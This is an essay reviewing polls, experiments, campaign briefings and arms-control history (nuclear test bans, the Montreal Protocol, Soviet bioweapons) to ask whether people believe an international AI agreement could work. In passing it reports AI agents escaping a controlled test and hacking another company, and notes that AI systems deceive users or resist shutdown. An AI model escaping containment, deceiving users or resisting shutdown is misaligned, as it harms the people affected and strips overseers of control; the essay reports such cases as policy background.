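The poll had no control group of voters who answered twice without hearing about China, so some people may have changed their answer because being asked again suggested that they should. But Generation Z respondents, who distrusted the Chinese Communist Party least, hardly changed their answers, which suggests that the reminder about China mattered more than the repetition. This evidence is weak because the Generation Z sample was small.

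The poll measured the reminder's effect on support for limits on American developers. Voters answered the question about trust only once, so the poll can't show whether the reminder made them more doubtful that China would keep an agreement. Its sponsor still drew the lesson for campaigners that the Chinese threat "can soften support for restrictions", while noting that fast development remained a minority position.

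Voters in the poll could not choose a limit that also applied to China, and Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that this matters. In July and August 2026 the firm played messages about AI to focus groups, whose members turned dials to show their reactions. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement. Fear of China can therefore lead people to favour either faster development or a treaty, depending on what they think the alternatives are. But these were a few men in focus groups, and their support doesn't show that they expected China to comply.

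Some liberal participants feared that companies would flout domestic AI regulations or that the government would enforce them incompetently, and one woman asked who was "regulating the regulators". Engagious also found that warnings from Musk and two other AI executives did little to persuade conservatives, although liberals found them fairly convincing. GovAI's one successful article might therefore work less well today, at least on conservatives.

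### Hearing arguments on both sides

In February 2024, the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 3,610 registered voters online. For each proposal, respondents read a briefing, rated arguments for and against it, and then said whether they favoured it. The researchers had experts from both sides review the text for accuracy and balance.

In Program for Public Consultation (2024), about two-thirds of the sample considered a treaty under which states would set safety rules for large-scale AI, disclose their projects and admit inspectors from an international agency. The argument for it was that an AI problem in one country could spread to all. The argument against was that private companies can develop AI almost anywhere, and that an agency with the power to inspect them would violate national sovereignty. The report also gives results for a treaty banning lethal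 autonomous weapons. The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) repeated the weapons question with 1,202 adults in summer 2025.

| Proposal | Found a main argument for it convincing | Found a main argument against it convincing | Favoured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty creating an AI agency, 2024 | 85% | 58% | 77% |
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons, 2024 | 89% | 54% | 81% |
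| Treaty banning autonomous weapons, 2025 | 81% | 60% | 74% |

At least a third of those asked about the agency found the argument against it convincing but favoured it anyway. Some of the support was lukewarm, though. Only 67% rated the proposal above 5 on a scale of 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", so at least a tenth of all respondents favoured a treaty they found no better than tolerable.

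These surveys don't show how many people doubted that the treaties would work. The argument against the agency combined a claim about feasibility, that AI can be developed almost anywhere, with an objection to the agency's powers. The argument against the weapons treaty was that states and terrorists who refused to sign or broke it would gain an advantage, and also that AI weapons would reduce casualties. A respondent could find either argument convincing without expecting anyone to cheat.

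The surveys also don't show that the arguments changed anyone's mind, because nobody gave a verdict before reading them. The researchers could have measured the arguments' effect by asking a random third of the sample for a verdict after the briefing alone.

Support for the weapons treaty fell seven points between the two surveys. It fell from 85% to 77% among Democrats and from 78% to 63% among independents, but only from 77% to 75% among Republicans. Part of the drop may have occurred because the first survey covered registered voters and the second covered all adults.

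Respondents could only accept or reject each treaty, so they did not have to choose between international and national rules. When Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, had people in seven countries choose between regulatory proposals, Americans showed no clear preference for international or national rules. In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute made respondents choose between options for several domestic rules, with an objection attached to each option. Across eight ways of asking about federal oversight, support ranged from 59% to 78%. Americans therefore seem to support regulation even after hearing counterarguments, but the level of support depends on how pollsters ask.

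### A lecture on extinction

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He talked for 13 minutes, then the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of the 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

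The audience's average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 left it unchanged. Those who had previously heard only a little about the subject moved most, with nine of the 15 raising their estimate and none lowering it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. The share of the audience who agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

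The lecture probably persuaded some newcomers, because they had little time to hear about the subject from anyone else. But some attendees may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and the researchers had no comparison group. The audience was also unusual. Its average estimate before the talk was about 50%, while the median AI researcher in a large 2023 survey answered 5% to a similar question.

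These results measure how afraid people are and how much priority they give the issue. The question about extinction told people to assume that AI companies would "proceed largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers can't show whether they thought governments could intervene successfully. Someone who leaves a lecture more afraid might come to expect a treaty once leaders share that fear, if Finke is right that frightened governments accept inspections. Another listener might conclude that nobody will stop the companies in time.

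A broader audience may respond better to messages about harms close to home. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that such harms, including job losses and damage to mental health, raise more concern than extinction does. Fear of catastrophe may not be necessary for support, since participants in the Engagious focus groups supported six measures, including stronger export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about future catastrophes.

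### Emails to state legislators

The largest experiment on politicians tested whether they would pay attention. In late 2021 Schiff and Schiff, who study AI policy at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email almost all American state legislators, about 7,300 people. Each legislator received one of six messages at random, with an invitation to a webinar on AI. Some messages told a story, such as one about growing competition with China or one about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Others gave expert information with a fact sheet, and a control message only introduced the think tank.

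Legislators sent a story were 30% more likely to engage than those sent the control message, and expert information worked about equally well. Legislators counted as engaged if they clicked on a story or fact sheet, registered for the webinar or attended it. Messages about ethics and society did as well as those about economics and geopolitics.

This experiment randomly assigned thousands of real politicians, so it is much stronger evidence than the Harvard survey, but only about attention. A legislator who clicked on the story about China might have come away wanting a treaty, dismissing one or planning to subsidise American chipmakers. Schiff and Schiff also found that legislators in states without AI laws were more likely to engage, which suggests that legislators are more receptive to information when they have less experience of the subject.

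### ControlAI's briefings

Since late 2024 ControlAI has briefed British parliamentarians and asked them to sign a statement. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, 93 from Westminster and 32 from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. According to an assessment co-written by the blogger lgonza, ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who had not supported the campaign beforehand signed after meeting it.

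This is an impressive result for a team of about three people who started with no contacts in Parliament. Most signatories would probably not have found the statement on their own, so the campaign almost certainly caused many of the signatures. It is harder to tell whether the campaign changed their beliefs, because there was no control group and politicians chose whether to accept a meeting.

An invented example shows how much this choice could matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 parliamentarians already agree with the statement but have never seen it. ControlAI invites everyone, and 80 of the 100 sympathisers accept, and so do 80 of the other 900. If every sympathiser it meets signs and nobody else does, 160 meetings produce 80 signatures, a conversion rate of 50% without anyone having changed their mind.

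The assessors also declare a conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded and which works with the campaign. They relied partly on ControlAI's own figures and let it comment on their draft. They compare ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other campaigns, but recruitment rates can't show whether a campaign changed people's minds or found people who already agreed.

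The statement says that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security" and asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI systems. It doesn't address whether an international agreement would work. A politician could sign because they want a British law, while expecting the United States and China to reject any treaty. The signatures therefore measure signatories' stated support for domestic regulation.

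Leticia García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's work with British parliamentarians, had briefed lawmakers on the threat from AI in 140 meetings by February 2026. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, she says that many parliamentarians were surprised to learn that engineers had not programmed AI systems to deceive users or resist being shut down, which suggests that the briefings taught them something about the danger. She also says that an international ban still needs "credible pathways to a robust and effective agreement".

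One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to ask what they could do about the problem, since a person could go home "very aware" and still not know what to do. García Martínez now mentions possible next steps earlier in her meetings. A politician who accepts that AI is dangerous but sees nothing useful to do may look indifferent. Information about how a measure would work could matter more to that politician than another warning.

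### What people think others want

People can also misjudge whether others would support an agreement. García Martínez showed an early version of the campaign to several MPs and staff, who told her that nobody would sign a statement containing the word "extinction". More than 100 parliamentarians later signed one. The first ten or so signatures were the hardest to get. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing her to colleagues, and recruitment became easier.

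The MPs and staff were too pessimistic about other people's views. Visible signatures may then have corrected the same mistake in others by showing that taking a position was safer than they thought. But García Martínez also credits the growing harm from deepfakes and the rapid progress of AI, and nobody recorded what each politician expected of colleagues before seeing the list.

Researchers have studied this kind of mistake much more closely in climate politics. The economist Peter Andre and colleagues surveyed nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries and reported in 2024 that 69% were willing to contribute 1% of their income to fight global warming. On average, people thought only 43% of others in their country would. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) reports that language models can predict how much support people perceive,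 so the misjudgements seem to follow a pattern.

Correcting the mistake can change what citizens support. In an experiment with American adults, Andre and other colleagues told some participants how many Americans were trying to fight climate change or thought people should. These participants became more willing to donate to the cause and more supportive of climate policies. The effects were strongest among people who doubted the threat of global warming.

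Politicians have been harder to correct. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed American state legislative politicians in 2012 and 2014 and found that those in both parties, especially Republicans, overestimated how conservative their voters were. Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later invited 2,346 legislators to look up their own constituents' opinions online. Only 11% did. Those who did judged their constituents' views no more accurately afterwards.

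No comparable experiment on AI agreements appears to exist, though one would be worth running. In the Maryland survey, 71% of Republicans favoured the treaty creating an AI agency. A Democratic senator who assumed that Republican voters opposed it might think ratification more likely after hearing this figure, but the figure should not reassure a colleague who expects China to hide its chips.

Such a correction would also have to state accurately how firm the support is. Many voters in the 2024 poll changed their answer during the interview after they were reminded about China. A legislator told only that most voters want a treaty could become too confident that they would still want it after a hostile campaign.

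### A pilot study of feasibility beliefs

The pilot study that measured feasibility had 42 participants from a Telegram channel linked to LessWrong, an online forum where AI risk is a common topic. About half first imagined being the American president during a crisis. In the scenario, China's AI was rapidly improving itself, Beijing was about to give it control of its military, and advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike. Of this group, 38% authorised the strike. All participants then estimated the chance of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China within 100 years. *conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* reports the average estimates.

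| Cooperation between the United States and China | No scenario | After the crisis scenario |
|---|---|---|
| An agreement not to use AI to develop new biological or chemical weapons | 39% | 48% |
| Mutual inspections of AI laboratories and data centres | 23% | 28% |
| A jointly monitored project that does most AI research | 13% | 20% |
| A mutual and robust pause in AI development | 13% | 19% |

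All four estimates were higher after the scenario. A combined test gave a p-value of 0.04, so differences this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the scenario had no effect. But each participant made all four estimates, so a few unusually optimistic people in one group could have raised all four for that group. If the test treated the estimates as independent, it overstated the evidence.

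The sample was also far too small to measure effects of this size. If individual estimates typically differed from the average by about 25 percentage points, a study with 21 people in each group could reliably detect only differences of about 22 points or more. Detecting a five-point difference would take about 400 people in each group.

A later trial put a similar crisis to about 40 Americans and found no significant change in their attitudes to cooperation. Conservatives were more willing than liberals to authorise the strike (90% versus 20%), but the two groups' attitudes to cooperation did not differ significantly. The trial measured support for cooperation, which most participants already strongly favoured, so there was little room for it to rise. The two studies don't contradict each other, because a crisis could make cooperation seem more likely to people who already wanted it.

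### A trial that explains verification

None of these experiments explained how inspectors would catch a violation or told people what a rival government had said about AI. Maryland's briefing mentioned inspections but not how they would find hidden projects. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, a newer experiment registered in June 2026, lists AI regulation among its main outcomes but has none on whether people think an international agreement could work.

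A trial of 1,600 adults, split into four equal groups, could fill the gap. The first group would read about how inspectors count chips, search for data centres and check computing records. The second would read Xi Jinping's call to keep AI "always under human control" and Tarun Chhabra's case for distrusting Beijing. The third would read everything given to the first two groups, and the fourth would read an unrelated text of similar length. Researchers could then separate the effect of explaining verification from that of quoting a rival.

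A week before the reading, everyone would answer the four feasibility questions about a treaty between the United States and China capping training runs, and say whether they wanted it. They would answer the same questions again after the reading, with a "don't know" option both times. The week's gap would make people less likely to repeat their first answers from memory.

An explanation of verification should mainly affect people who share Tom's doubt about detection, and the first answers would identify them. If they made up half of the 1,600, the trial could detect a five-point effect among them alone, assuming estimates vary as much as in the calculation for the pilot study. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) cites earlier studies in which conversations with AI shifted political attitudes by ten points or more. A five-point effect is therefore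 a reasonable target, though a short text may persuade less than a conversation.

The text on verification would have to describe the weaknesses of verification, because a purely reassuring text would test the effect of advertising. To check whether people had learned anything, researchers could ask how likely two secret sites are to be detected, one with 29,000 chips this year and one with 800 chips in two years. Reassurance alone would raise both estimates. People who had understood the text should think the first site much easier to find than the second, and some might reasonably become more pessimistic about the treaty as a whole.

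The researchers should interview everyone again a month later and offer them a chance to write to their representative. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* warns that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always match. Someone might come to believe that inspections could work and still do nothing, or write in support of a treaty they think will fail.

Campaigners could run a similar trial with politicians. ControlAI, for example, could take the next 100 parliamentarians who accept a meeting, brief a random half at once and brief the others three months later. An independent researcher would question all 100 confidentially just before the second half was briefed. Since all 100 would have accepted a meeting, willingness to meet could not explain a difference between the halves. With only 50 people in each half, though, the trial could reliably detect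 only differences of about 14 points or more.

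## Whether experience changes minds

People may learn more from events than from arguments. If AI causes harm, they have a reason to want limits but learn little about whether limits would hold. If inspectors show that they can catch a cheat, people learn mainly about detection, and if a rival keeps its promise, they learn mainly about its good faith. An experience can therefore increase support for an agreement without increasing confidence that it would work, or the reverse.

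### Harm from AI in 2026

Two sets of events could have changed American opinion in 2026. In the summer, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked another company. In September, a researcher publicly left Anthropic over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and major AI companies called for a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 69% of Americans said they had followed news of the companies' call for a slowdown.

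Several pollsters have asked the same question more than once. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares surveys of about 1,300 adults in February–March and June–July. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and Reuters/Ipsos asked in August and September about its effect on society. Two other series are more relevant to feasibility because they cover whether the government can regulate AI properly. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports one, and RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the other, from a Fox News poll.

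| Answer | Earlier | Later | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg) | 65%, Feb–Mar 2026 | 68%, Jun–Jul 2026 | Support |
| Oppose new data centres in their area (Annenberg) | 49%, Feb–Mar 2026 | 61%, Jun–Jul 2026 | Support for a local limit |
| AI will do more harm than good in daily life (Quinnipiac) | 55%, Mar 2026 | 53%, Sept 2026 | Fear |
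| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, Aug 2026 | 39%, Sept 2026 | Fear |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 62%, 2024 | 67%, Feb 2026 | Feasibility at home |
| Confident that the federal government can regulate AI properly (Fox News) | 39%, 2023 | 36%, Jan 2026 | Feasibility at home |

Fear and demand for regulation hardly moved. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since the pollster first asked the question in March, but the three-point rise could easily be chance, with about 1,300 respondents in each poll. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a sharper rise in concern in mid-September, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reports a similar one in Britain in the week of the warnings. Quinnipiac's poll, published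 on 30 September, found no such rise. The questions differ, so Americans may have grown more worried about AI's risks in general without expecting more harm in their own lives.

The changes may have been small partly because demand for regulation was already high. In May, before either set of events, a Fox News poll found that 77% of registered voters thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*).

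The larger shifts in fear came earlier. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans in the Quinnipiac University Poll who expected AI to do more harm than good rose from 44% to 55%. In Pew Research Center surveys, which go back further, the share who felt more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and was 52% again in June 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks before the 2022 survey, so many people probably first tried it or heard of it between that survey and the next. If ChatGPT caused the jump, people changed their minds because they used or heard about a capable AI system, rather than because of an accident.

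Only opposition to local data centres rose sharply during 2026. A change in the sample can't explain this, because opposition rose by 12.5 points among the 1,241 people Annenberg interviewed both times, according to its topline report. But the trend began well before the summer. Change Research (2026) found that voters' support for building data centres across the country fell from 65% in March 2025 to 45% in December and about 36% in April 2026, as large construction projects became visible in many communities.

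Those who oppose data centres may not be thinking about dangerous AI. In March Quinnipiac gave opponents three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of the options mentioned danger from AI itself, so the poll didn't measure how many opponents also had that in mind. New York and Texas have since paused permits for large data centres. Local harm therefore coincided with both public opposition and state action, but a pause in one state does little to limit AI when developers can build in another.

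### Confidence that regulation can work

Pew's five-point rise in doubt about the government combines a fall among Republicans with a larger rise among Democrats. The share with little or no confidence fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. Joe Biden was president during the first survey and Donald Trump during the second. Many people seem to have been judging who was in charge, much as Pew found in other countries.

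People evidently draw different conclusions from the same events, and the change of president doesn't fully explain why. Democrats also became more doubtful that companies would develop AI responsibly (from 59% to 65%), while Republicans became less doubtful (from 60% to 53%), although no election had replaced the companies' leaders. Since 2023, the share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity has risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives has stayed at about 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

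Both series on confidence in regulation end before the summer, so they can't show whether the incidents raised or lowered that confidence. In the AP-NORC poll reported by the Los Angeles Times in October, few Americans thought either party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of Trump's performance on it. A single poll can't show a trend, but this one suggests high demand for regulation and little faith in the politicians who would have to provide it.

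No pollster appears to have asked both before and after these events whether an international agreement could work. Annenberg asked in its first survey how AI would affect relations between the United States and China, and 43% expected a negative effect, 5% expected a positive one and 30% were not sure, according to its first topline report. People who expect relations to worsen have some reason to doubt that the two governments would sign a treaty. Annenberg did not repeat the question in the summer. Its later report labels the question "U.S. competition with China", which is a different matter, since AI could worsen relations and still help the United States compete.

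### What the comparisons cannot show

Even a large change between two surveys would not show that the incidents caused it. Everyone in the country lived through the same months, so no comparison group missed the news. During those months Americans also saw more data centres being built, heard predictions of job losses and went through an election campaign in which AI was an issue. Annenberg's second survey ended on 19 July, so it could have captured only the earliest reactions to the summer's news and none to September's.

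Asking people whether they had heard the news would not solve the problem, because those who follow AI closely were probably more worried to begin with and might have become more so anyway. A better method is to compare people who happened to be interviewed before the news with those interviewed after it. Annenberg interviewed 652 people between 16 and 28 June and another 668 between 7 and 19 July. If a major incident had become public between those periods, comparing the two groups would have come close to an experiment. With samples that small, though, only a difference of about seven points or more would have been distinguishable from chance, and most of the changes in the table are smaller.

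The evidence from politicians is even thinner. García Martínez, a campaigner who wants more demand for action on AI, says that sexualised deepfakes led some British parliamentarians to ask whether existing law was adequate and to seek a deeper understanding of AI. This suggests that demand for action is growing, but deepfakes don't show legislators whether China would admit inspectors.

### The dispute over detecting nuclear tests

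The debate over banning nuclear tests better shows what a demonstration can do, because opponents of a ban argued for three decades that the Soviet Union could cheat undetected. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive fallout, and one of the crew died. Fear of fallout spread and led to demand for a ban, but it could not settle whether a ban was enforceable.

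In July and August 1958, scientists from eight countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in Geneva to study whether nuclear tests could be detected. This Conference of Experts concluded that a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships could detect most tests. Underground tests were difficult to identify because seismometers also record earthquakes. For earthquakes as strong as a five-kiloton explosion, the experts thought the network could rule out a test about 90% of the time. Between 20 and 100 events a year would remain ambiguous, and inspectors might have to visit the sites. The day after the conference ended, President Eisenhower proposed treaty negotiations and offered to suspend American tests.

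The agreement among the scientists soon broke down. American underground tests that October produced weaker seismic signals than the experts had assumed. Albert Latter, a physicist at RAND, then calculated that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity might give a signal some 300 times weaker. Soviet scientists rejected the new American data, and many suspected it was a pretext. The tests had changed the beliefs of some Americans, making them more pessimistic.

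Opponents of a ban also exaggerated how hard it was to detect nuclear tests. The Atomic Energy Commission, which built America's bombs, announced in 1958 that nobody had detected its first fully underground test from more than 250 miles away. The journalist I. F. Stone found that government seismologists had recorded it in Alaska, about 2,300 miles away, and the commission corrected its statement. The people who said checking was infeasible had an interest in saying so, as with the chip industry's claims about location tracking.

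By early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Suppose that a year's records contained 50 ambiguous events, five of them secret tests and the rest earthquakes, and that inspectors chose sites at random. Three inspections would have a 28% chance of reaching at least one of the tests, and seven would have a 55% chance. In practice, inspectors would have chosen better than at random, and a much lower chance might have deterred a government that feared exposure. But neither side would move further, partly because Soviet leaders regarded inspectors as spies.

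The governments avoided the dispute by leaving out the tests they could not agree how to check. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 prohibited nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each country could detect the other's tests from outside. The US Senate approved it 80 to 19. Testing continued underground for decades, so the treaty did much more to reduce fallout than to slow the arms race. Fear from the Cuban Missile Crisis the year before may have made both governments willing to sign, but the narrower terms also made signing much easier.

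### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, stopped nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration declined, saying it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable and could not adequately verify a ban. The following May an American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismometers near both countries' test sites. In July American scientists began recording at Karkaralinsk in Kazakhstan, within about 200 kilometres of the main Soviet test site. They later added two more stations.

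The stations showed that the hard rock of Kazakhstan carried high-frequency waves well, which would make small explosions easier to identify. More surprisingly, they showed that Moscow would let American scientists work near one of its most secret places. But when the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, the Americans had to switch off their instruments during the tests. They could still record chemical explosions that their hosts set off for them that September.

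In May 1988 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment published a study of how well seismologists could detect nuclear tests. It judged that countries could monitor explosions above 10 kilotons with high confidence, that they would need stations inside the Soviet Union to monitor smaller ones, and that tests below one or two kilotons could go undetected. Legislators could use these thresholds to assess how much military value a test small enough to escape detection would have.

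It is harder to show that the stations changed legislators' minds. The best evidence is a vote on 8 August 1986, about a month after the first station began recording. The House of Representatives voted 234 to 155 to stop all but the smallest American nuclear tests for a year if the Soviet Union also stopped and accepted monitoring on its territory. Supporters could cite the station in Kazakhstan as evidence that the Soviet Union would accept monitoring.

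But the House had already called for new talks on a complete ban that February, by 268 to 148, before anyone had installed a seismometer. The Senate had passed a similar appeal by 77 to 22 in 1984, before Gorbachev came to power. Those appeals were not binding, so the August vote may still reflect greater confidence. In May 1987, when the stations had been running for most of a year, the House passed a measure similar to August's, but by a smaller margin. A member who wanted a ban could also vote for one without having changed their mind about whether tests could be detected. Nobody seems to have surveyed members about detection before and after the stations opened.

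The rival explanation is that relations between the two countries improved first, and that this led to both the stations and the later restraint. The order of events supports this explanation, since Gorbachev's moratorium and his first summit with Reagan both came before the agreement to install seismometers, which required his government's permission. An earlier episode also supports it. In March 1960 the two sides were close to a deal to ban all but the smaller underground tests. That May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, a summit in Paris collapsed and the deal was lost, although seismology had not changed.

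Congress did not impose a testing moratorium until 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia and France had suspended their tests. The Senate voted for it by 68 to 26. The law halted American tests for nine months, allowed a few more until 1996 and then prohibited them unless another country tested. President Bush opposed these terms but signed the bill, which also funded a particle accelerator in his home state of Texas. The stations had been in place for six years by then, which suggests that detection was not the main obstacle for those who changed their position in 1992.

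Demonstrations could still help while relations were improving. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999) the political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues that Soviet and American scientists helped persuade Gorbachev to show restraint and accept inspection. If so, the project in Kazakhstan both resulted from better relations and contributed to them. In 1988 the two governments measured explosions at each other's test sites in an official joint experiment. In 1990 the Senate unanimously approved a treaty limiting the size of underground tests, which had been waiting since 1974, with stronger verification added. Doubts about verification had been one of the stated reasons for the delay, so the 1990 vote is better evidence than the 1986 vote that a demonstration can help, although the effect of demonstrations can't be separated from that of the end of the Cold War.

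In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against a treaty banning all nuclear tests, almost entirely along party lines. The Cold War was over, and the treaty provided for a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations, supported by 16 laboratories. Opponents still doubted that the network could catch very small tests. They also argued that America might need to test its own weapons, an objection that better monitoring would not address.

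Scientists could copy part of the Kazakhstan project for AI. An American and a Chinese academy might agree to meter one data centre in each country and check its computing records. Such a trial would need Beijing's permission, so it would address Marta's doubt about willingness as well as Tom's doubt about detection. It would reveal much less about hidden sites than the seismometers did, because a meter measures only what happens inside its own data centre. An underground explosion shakes the ground for hundreds of kilometres, so a seismic station could detect a test that its hosts had not declared.

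### An agreement that states kept

Many countries have complied with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the public could see them do it. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy ozone. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later governments agreed to halve their use of the main gases by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for richer countries forward from 2000 to 1996.

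This sequence fits the idea that early success makes people willing to promise more, but the evidence of harm also grew and substitutes became available. In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was declining over populated regions too. Nine days later the chemical company DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, said it would stop production. The treaty had not yet come into force, so DuPont was reacting to evidence of harm and the prospect of rules, not to other countries' compliance.

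A later violation is more useful for judging agreements with China. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising since about 2012, although production should have ended everywhere by 2010. The following year another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the rise to eastern China. The Chinese government tightened enforcement, and emissions fell. People can cite the case as evidence that China will break promises or that violations will come to light, although this one took six years to discover. The factories appear to have been evading Chinese law as well as the treaty, so their conduct is poor evidence of how the government would behave if it wanted to cheat.

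As with advanced chips today, a few companies controlled most of the supply of ozone-depleting chemicals. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it, which gave them a reason to join. AI is harder to regulate in other ways. No government expected chlorofluorocarbons to bring it military dominance, the companies could sell substitutes, and anyone downwind could detect a violation. Lord Clement-Jones cited the protocol to argue that a moratorium on superintelligence was achievable, but it is stronger evidence that states can agree quickly than that they would give up an advantage over a rival.

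### An agreement that a state broke

The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is closer to what treaty sceptics fear. By the mid-1970s it included Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organisation whose laboratories and factories did ordinary medical work as well as developing weapons. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible for years, though American officials suspected a weapons plant. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

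The discovery increased demand for inspections, and in the mid-1990s governments began negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2001 George W. Bush's administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats and would expose American commercial and defence secrets. Yet in 1997 the Senate had approved the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive inspections, by 74 votes to 26. Senators knew by then that Moscow had cheated on biological weapons, so knowing this was not enough to make them reject every verified agreement. Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for, because germs are much easier to hide than large chemical stocks.

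AI training currently falls between those two cases. It resembles biology because the same equipment can serve civilian and forbidden purposes, and because the best evidence of cheating might come from an insider. Unlike a laboratory, a large training run is still hard to hide, but AI will become more like biology if the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling.

The Soviet case also shows why years without a reported violation can be misleading. A legislator might start out thinking a rival is equally likely to be complying or cheating. If outsiders have only a 5% chance each year of discovering a violation, a cheat has a 60% chance of going undetected for ten years, so a decade without a discovery should raise the legislator's estimate of compliance only from 50% to 63%. If the annual chance of discovery is 30%, the estimate should rise to 97%. The same reasoning applies to the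 channel for AI incidents that the United States and China agreed to create in September. If no reports come through it in its first year, it may be because nothing serious happened or because one side kept quiet, and observers could tell which only if they had independent ways of learning about incidents.

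## Whether institutions change minds

If the channel for AI incidents goes unused, observers will need an independent way to find out why, which institutions could provide. Institutions could also raise confidence in an agreement in other ways. The agreement's terms could make cheating easier to spot or less attractive. A standing body of scientists or inspectors could publish findings that people on both sides trust. A legislature could hire its own engineers so that members don't have to rely on companies or campaigners for technical advice. Researchers have tested the effect of terms in large experiments, but nearly all of these measured support for an agreement rather than confidence in it. Evidence on safety institutes and congressional experts mostly covers what they do and who consults them, and rarely how they affect anyone's beliefs.

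### The terms of an agreement

The most detailed evidence on how an agreement's terms affect public support comes from climate policy. *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design* (Bechtel and Scheve, 2013) reports a conjoint experiment in which YouGov interviewed 8,500 adults in France, Germany, Britain and the United States in the summer of 2012. Each person saw four pairs of imaginary climate agreements and chose one from each pair. The researchers set the terms of every agreement at random, so the difference in how often people chose agreements with and without a particular term measures that term's effect. The table gives effects for the four countries together, from an earlier working paper, *Public Support for Global Climate Cooperation* (2012).

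| Term | Compared with | Change in the chance of choosing the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 80 countries take part | 20 countries | +9 points |
| 160 countries take part | 20 countries | +15 points |
| It costs 1% of GDP | 0.5% of GDP | −10 points |
| Countries pay in proportion to current emissions | Only rich countries pay | +5 to 7 points |
| Medium penalty for missing a target | No penalty | −2 points |
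| High penalty for missing a target | No penalty | −5 points |

People also preferred monitoring by an independent commission to self-monitoring by governments. A low penalty made an agreement more attractive in France and Germany but not in Britain or the United States. The researchers expressed each penalty as a cost to the average household in the country that missed its target, so respondents may have disliked high penalties because they pictured paying the bill themselves, not because they wanted violators to go unpunished.

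Bechtel and Scheve infer that some terms were popular because people thought they would make the agreement work. Raising participation from 20 to 160 countries increased support by 20 points among people who already strongly favoured climate cooperation, but by only 9 points among the rest. This fits their inference because people who care most about emissions have the most reason to ask whether a treaty would cut them. Fairness mattered too. Respondents who gave more in a gift-card game when the other player gave more were almost twice as sensitive to participation as everyone else. Respondents did not estimate how likely an agreement was to succeed, so we don't know how much of the effect came from beliefs about feasibility.

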